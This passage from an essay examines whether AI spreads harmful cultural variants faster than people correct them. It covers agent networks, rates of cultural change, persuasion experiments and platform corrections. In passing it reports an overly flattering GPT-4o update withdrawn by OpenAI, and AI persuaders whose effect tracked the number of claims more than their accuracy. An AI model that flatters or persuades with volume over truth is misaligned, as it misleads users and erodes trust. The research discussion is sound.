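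The agents also conversed less than the screenshots suggested. David Holtz (2026) studied the first few days and found that more than 93 per cent of comments received no reply and that about a third of messages were exact copies of a few templates. Ming Li, Xirui Li and Tianyi Zhou (2026) found that individual agents hardly changed what they wrote in response to one another.

Moltbook could meet all three requirements, since agents can store what they read, repeat it and choose among posts. The copied templates show that text was passed on, but not why. A template may have spread because agents tended to repeat it, or because a few owners had told many agents to post it.

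An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would run several isolated networks, record every instruction that owners gave their agents, and introduce the same messages into each network with equal exposure. If the same message spread most widely in most of the networks, and agents were still repeating it weeks later without being instructed to, its spread would have depended only on its own traits and the agents.

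## How fast culture changes, and how fast people correct it

Most of the odd patterns that AI systems have spread so far didn't last. Microsoft suppressed Sydney within weeks, and "delve" fell out of favour within about two years. According to Premise 5, AI will in future spread harmful variants faster than anyone can notice and correct them. Researchers have measured the speed of change in several ways but have hardly begun to measure the speed of correction, and testing the premise requires both.

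### Arrowheads, pots and animal bodies

Biologists often measure evolution in darwins. If a trait has an average size of x₁ at one time and x₂ after t million years, the rate in darwins is

|ln x₂ − ln x₁| / t.

Because the formula uses logarithms, it measures only proportional change. It counts an arrowhead that grows from 2 to 3 centimetres and a house that grows from 20 to 30 metres as having changed equally.

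*The Pace of Cultural Evolution* (Perreault, 2012) compares 573 rates of change in artefacts, including the thickness of pots, the length of arrowheads and the depth of pit houses, with 503 rates of change in the bodies of living and fossil animals. The table shows typical rates over two intervals, with the change in size in brackets.

| Interval | Animals | Artefacts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 14,707 darwins (1.5%) | 21,989 darwins (2.2%) |
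| 1,000 years | 61 darwins (6%) | 349 darwins (42%) |

Artefacts changed faster than animals over both intervals, but the gap was much wider over 1,000 years. Perreault had expected culture to change faster, partly because people improve things on purpose. But tradition can also keep culture from changing. Japanese smiths, for example, made swords by essentially the same steps for nearly 700 years.

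In both groups, the measured rate was much lower over long intervals. For artefacts, it fell to about a quarter each time the interval grew tenfold.

### Songs, cars, novels and medical papers

Ben Lambert, Armand Leroi and colleagues (2020) studied more recent culture. According to Scientific American's *Pop Culture’s Rate of Change May Mirror Organic Evolution*, they used 17,094 songs from the American charts (1960–2010), 2,210 car models (1950–2010), 2,203 novels (1840–1890) and 170,577 clinical articles from the *British Medical Journal* (1960–2008). They measured how fast traits changed, such as loud guitars in songs, engine power in cars and the topics of novels and articles. They then compared these rates with those of moths, snails, Darwin's finches and other animals that biologists had watched evolve for decades.

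Overall, culture changed no faster than the animals did. According to ZME Science, about a quarter of the cultural traits tended to return to an average level after moving away from it. Leroi thinks this is because audiences like things to be somewhat new but not too new. Guitar rock, for example, goes out of fashion, begins to sound fresh again and comes back.

In Inside Science's *Which Evolves Faster, Culture or Biology?* (2020), Perreault objects to the choice of animals because most of them breed about once a year, and argues that a fair comparison would use a species that lives as long as people do. Leroi agrees that culture changes faster than human bodies, but replies that a song can inspire new songs within about a year, so a fast-breeding animal is a reasonable match. He also expects that computers, which the study left out, would have changed much faster.

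The result also depends on which traits researchers track. Inside Science notes that the general topics of medical articles stayed much the same for fifty years while treatments changed rapidly. So a harmful treatment could have become popular and disappeared without affecting the topics.

Past rates also do not set a limit for the future. *Game-Changing Innovations* describes a model in which culture can shift suddenly because it alters the conditions of its own evolution, for instance when an invention allows the population to grow. Live Science's *Does written language speed up or slow down cultural change?* reports that researchers still disagree about whether writing made culture change faster or slower.

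### Why a short burst looks so fast

Use of "delve" in science and technology podcasts was 44 per cent above its expected level about 1.3 years after ChatGPT's release. That is a rate of ln(1.44) / 1.3, or 0.28 log units a year. In darwins, which are log units per million years, the rate is 280,000, about 15 times the rate estimated from Perreault's figures for artefacts over a similar interval.

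The comparison is misleading, partly because the traits differ so much. An arrowhead that became 44 per cent longer might no longer fly well, but a rare word can become 44 per cent more common if a few more speakers use it. Researchers also singled out "delve" because ChatGPT used it so often, while Perreault collected whatever measurements archaeologists had published.

The measured rate of change also depends on the length of the interval. By early 2026, about 3.2 years after ChatGPT's release, use of "delve" was 15 per cent below its expected level, an average fall of only 0.05 log units a year. A researcher who stopped after 1.3 years would have reported a rise more than five times as fast. Anyone measuring over a century would probably miss the episode.

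Measurement errors also make change look faster over short intervals, because an error doesn't shrink when less time has passed, as O'Meara and Beaulieu (2024) explain in *Noise leads to the perceived increase in evolutionary rates over short time scales*. If archaeologists misjudge the change in a pot's thickness by 2 per cent, the error adds about 20,000 darwins over one year, nearly as much as Perreault's typical rate for artefacts, but only 20 over 1,000 years.

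O'Meara and Beaulieu tested this effect in biology by randomly shuffling the amounts of change among the time intervals in a set of 5,886 rates. A model fitted to the shuffled data explained 85.6 per cent of the variation, almost as much as the 86.9 per cent the same kind of model explained in the real data. So most of the apparent acceleration came from dividing by short times. But noise can't explain all of Perreault's pattern. If the artefacts had only fluctuated, a tenfold longer interval would have cut the rate tenfold instead of the observed fourfold.

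We can't tell from these rates whether AI will change culture faster than people correct it, because the rates measure net change. A harmful custom that spread in one year and disappeared the next would barely affect them, however many people it hurt.

### Which steps AI can make faster

Before a new practice becomes common, somebody has to produce different versions, test which ones appeal to people and distribute the best. People then have to adopt the practice, which may mean changing their minds or habits and persuading their friends.

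AI can speed up some of these steps far more than others. Suppose promoting a new diet takes 32 weeks: one for writing, three for testing, two for distribution and 26 for people to try it and tell others. If AI made the first three steps a hundred times faster, the total would fall only to about 26 weeks, because people would still need as long to try the diet and tell others.

Testing is slow for a similar reason, because it uses up human attention. Suppose 2 per cent of readers click on a headline and an editor wants to find one that attracts 2.2 per cent. By the usual statistical standards, she needs about 80,000 readers for each headline. A language model could write 1,000 headlines in a few minutes, but comparing them this way would take 80 million readings. Cleverer methods drop weak headlines early but still need many readers.

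A large platform has that many readers, so the limit may hardly matter for clicks, but it matters much more for outcomes that take time. A company can learn within an hour which diet advert people like, but might need years to learn which diet keeps them healthy. Faster production and testing therefore help more with finding appealing variants than with finding beneficial ones, which supports the acceleration version of the separation claim.

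### Audiences made of language models

A company could use fewer human readers by having a language model simulate their responses. Luke Hewitt and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 predict the results of 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. The correlation between the predicted and actual effects was 0.85, and the model did just as well on experiments that were unpublished when its training ended.

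This is impressive, but the experiments covered many different subjects, and it is easier to tell a strong influence from a weak one than to choose between two similar messages. James Bisbee and colleagues (2024) found that ChatGPT's imitations of survey respondents had roughly the right average opinions but varied too little. The answers also changed with small differences in wording and with the month the researchers asked.

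The benefit of testing messages on a simulated audience depends heavily on its accuracy. Suppose the appeal of messages follows a bell curve. With a perfect test, the best of 10 messages would on average be 1.5 standard deviations more appealing than a typical one, and the best of 1,000 would be 3.2 standard deviations more appealing. If the simulated audience's scores have a correlation r with real appeal, choosing by those scores gains only r times as much. With r at 0.85, the winner of 1,000 would still be 2.8 standard deviations above average. With r at 0.4, it would be only 1.3 above, less than the 1.5 gained by testing 10 messages properly on people.

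Simulated audiences could therefore relax the limit set by human attention if they predict small differences accurately, but they can't remove it. Tastes change, so developers need new data from people to keep the simulations accurate. Without it, the selected messages will increasingly suit the model rather than the public. People could then ignore those messages, unless machines also decided what people saw.

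Simulations could also speed up correction. A health agency could test a thousand replies to a rumour before choosing a few to try on real people.

### How persuasive AI is, and for how long

AI might also shorten the last step by persuading people more effectively. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested how well AI persuades in four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026). In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the results with those of people who had chatted about something unrelated to politics.

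Ordinary people recruited online moved opinions by 4.7 points on average. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them by 8.3 points after choosing the topics and spending about eight paid hours on research. The AI systems did 4.6 points better than the debaters. In a separate experiment, people could give their £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

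The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at human speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted the conversation's effect well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

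A text that AI writes almost instantly can take a person over a minute to read, at an ordinary speed of about 240 words a minute. Human attention therefore still limits persuasion, but AI can fill each minute of attention with more arguments.

Most of the change in opinion had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. They found no lasting effect on donations. If the AI's effect had faded at a constant rate over ten months, it would have halved about every three and a half months. A single conversation therefore has little lasting effect, but if someone talks to a chatbot every day, the effect may not have time to fade.

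The experiments didn't measure whether the people who changed their minds went on to persuade others, which must happen for a variant to spread without the machine. They also used paid volunteers, whose median conversation lasted 14 minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that most campaigns could hold people's attention for that long, and they point out that a message's reach often matters more than its persuasiveness.

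### Corrections by companies and platforms

The fastest corrections have come from companies embarrassed by their own products. In February 2024 Google's Gemini drew racially diverse Nazi soldiers, and Google stopped it from drawing people about three weeks after launching the feature. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering update to GPT-4o within a week of releasing it.

These corrections were quick partly because so many people use so few systems. Yakura and colleagues compare the arrangement to a wheel with a chatbot at the hub. In their simulation of a social network, a source at the hub spread its preferred word much further than an ordinary speaker did, and reached people who had never been in contact with it. A developer who changes the chatbot can influence all of its users at once, but a new mistake would spread just as efficiently. A correction also depends on the company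 wanting to make it, and customers may want the old version back, as they did when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o itself.

Platforms can also change their rules. Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, banned answers written by ChatGPT five days after the chatbot's release. Enforcing the ban was harder, because moderators couldn't reliably detect such answers. In 2023 many of them went on strike when the company restricted their power to remove posts they suspected were written by AI. In 2025 English Wikipedia's editors made it easier to delete unchecked chatbot articles, but only those with obvious signs, such as references to books that don't exist.

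An older case shows that a correction can weaken over time. In January 2019 YouTube promised to recommend fewer conspiracy videos. Marc Faddoul, Guillaume Chaslot and Hany Farid (2020) tracked its recommendations and found that conspiracy videos had become about 70 per cent less common by May, but that this reduction later shrank to about 40 per cent.

These cases probably make correction look faster than it is. People know about them because somebody noticed a problem and complained. A harmful pattern that nobody has noticed can't appear on such a list, though it may have lasted much longer.

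### Acerbi's case that culture resists uniformity

More and more people also correct machine culture by avoiding words and sentence patterns that sound like AI. *AI与人* (刘, 2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, summarises the views of Alberto Acerbi, the anthropologist who tested ChatGPT's retelling of stories. Acerbi points out that globalisation has reduced the number of languages while new small-scale cultures have kept appearing. The article argues that people keep culture from becoming too uniform because they want to be distinctive, especially when they fear others will mistake their words for a machine's.

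Other researchers are less confident. *Homogenizing Effect of LLMs on Cognitive Diversity* (2025), a review of research in linguistics, psychology and computer science, warns that people who rely on the same few models may come to write and reason alike. Liu describes an experiment in which Indian and American participants wrote with AI suggestions. Writing within each country became more alike, and the Indian participants began to write more like the Americans.

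Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports an analysis of over 880,000 texts in which language models made writing styles more similar without changing the overall meaning. This finding fits Acerbi's optimism fairly well, but style matters too, because it carries clues about a writer's personality, background and mental health.

People can avoid something only if they can recognise it. In Axios' *AI is changing how we write and speak* (2026), the linguist Emily Bender says she does her best not to read machine-written text, but people often send it to her without her realising what it is. Hackenburg and colleagues note that labelling a message as AI-generated hasn't been found to make it less persuasive.

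Avoiding machine-like language also has drawbacks. Yakura and colleagues warn that words such as "delve" may become a sign of low skill or careless AI use. This could most hurt people who rely on chatbots to sound fluent in a second language, even if what they write is true.

The main weakness of Acerbi's argument as a reply to premise 5 is that it concerns uniformity, not harm. A culture could stay as varied as ever while the number of ideas that hurt their believers grows. The wish to be distinctive might even make people adopt a harmful diet because few others follow it.

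### Why changes in values may be harder to correct

A verbal quirk is easy to correct because people can point to it and lose little by giving it up. A change in values is harder to notice and to give up, because people judge it by the values they now hold. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, people were poor at detecting even falsehoods. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether they thought the other side had made things up (a correlation of 0.05).

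But values are sometimes visible. The Gemini pictures caused an outcry because many people saw a political attitude in them. People who disagree with a chatbot's politics have a strong motive to look for bias and publicise it, which gives contested values some protection. A gradual change in something few people argue about, such as how much time alone is normal, would have no such critics.

It is also uncertain how long machines' influence on values lasts. 刘 reports that biased autocomplete still affected people's opinions weeks later, including their views on the death penalty. That may be a misunderstanding, because in the published experiment on the death penalty, the gap of several weeks came before the writing, not after it.

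Jansson raises the opposite possibility, that AI could slow changes in values. Language models learn from existing text, so they could preserve today's norms and biases and spread them around the world. The danger would then come less from new harmful ideas than from old ones that persist after people have started to reject them. For example, a model trained mostly on old medical textbooks might keep repeating a mistake that doctors had already abandoned.

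### When spread outruns correction

A simple model shows what premise 5 requires. Suppose one person in 10,000 holds a harmful variant, and the number of holders doubles at regular intervals until few people are left to adopt it. Suppose also that the variant stops spreading as soon as the public notices the harm. The table, based on invented numbers, gives the share of people who hold the variant when the spread stops.

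| Time for the number of holders to double | Noticed after 6 months | Noticed after 12 months | Noticed after 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 0.03% | 0.08% | 0.6% |
| 2 months | 0.08% | 0.6% | 29% |
| 1 month | 0.6% | 29% | Over 99.9% |

The damage depends on how many times the variant doubles before people notice. If AI halves the doubling time, people must notice in half the time to keep the damage the same. Otherwise, the damage can far more than double. For example, if people notice after a year, cutting the doubling time from two months to one raises the variant's share at that point from 0.6 to 29 per cent.

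The table assumes that people don't notice a harmful practice sooner when it spreads faster. This is wrong for harms that appear at once. If a recipe makes people ill the same evening, the public may notice after the first thousand cases. Faster spread would make them notice sooner, but the number of victims would hardly change.

The assumption is much more realistic for harms that take years to appear. Smoking causes lung cancer decades after people start, so doctors would have had to wait for the cancers however quickly cigarettes had spread. Strong evidence appeared around 1950, when smoking was already common. It then took more than half a century for the share of American adults who smoked to fall from over 40 per cent to about 12. Premise 5 is therefore more plausible for variants whose harm is slow or hard to trace, such as a gradual loss of skills or friendships, than for those that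 hurt people quickly and visibly.

### What data would settle it

To test Premise 5, researchers would need to date each variant's first appearance, its peak, the first good evidence of harm, and the response of the public or a company. They could then count the doublings before correction and compare variants that spread mainly through AI with similar ones that spread mainly through people. The premise would gain support if the AI-spread variants went through more doublings and reached more people. It would fail if people noticed those variants proportionally sooner, for example in half the time when they spread twice as fast.

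The sample would have to include variants that never caused a scandal. Researchers could draw the sample at random from new health, investment or relationship advice in chatbot answers, and follow both the people who took the advice and similar people who didn't.

Studying how values change requires longer experiments. Researchers could randomly assign volunteers to AI assistants with different leanings for a year, and survey them monthly during that year and for a year afterward. They could also survey the volunteers' friends to see whether any change had spread. Half of the volunteers could receive regular summaries of how their answers had changed, which would show whether people who can see such a change want to reverse it.
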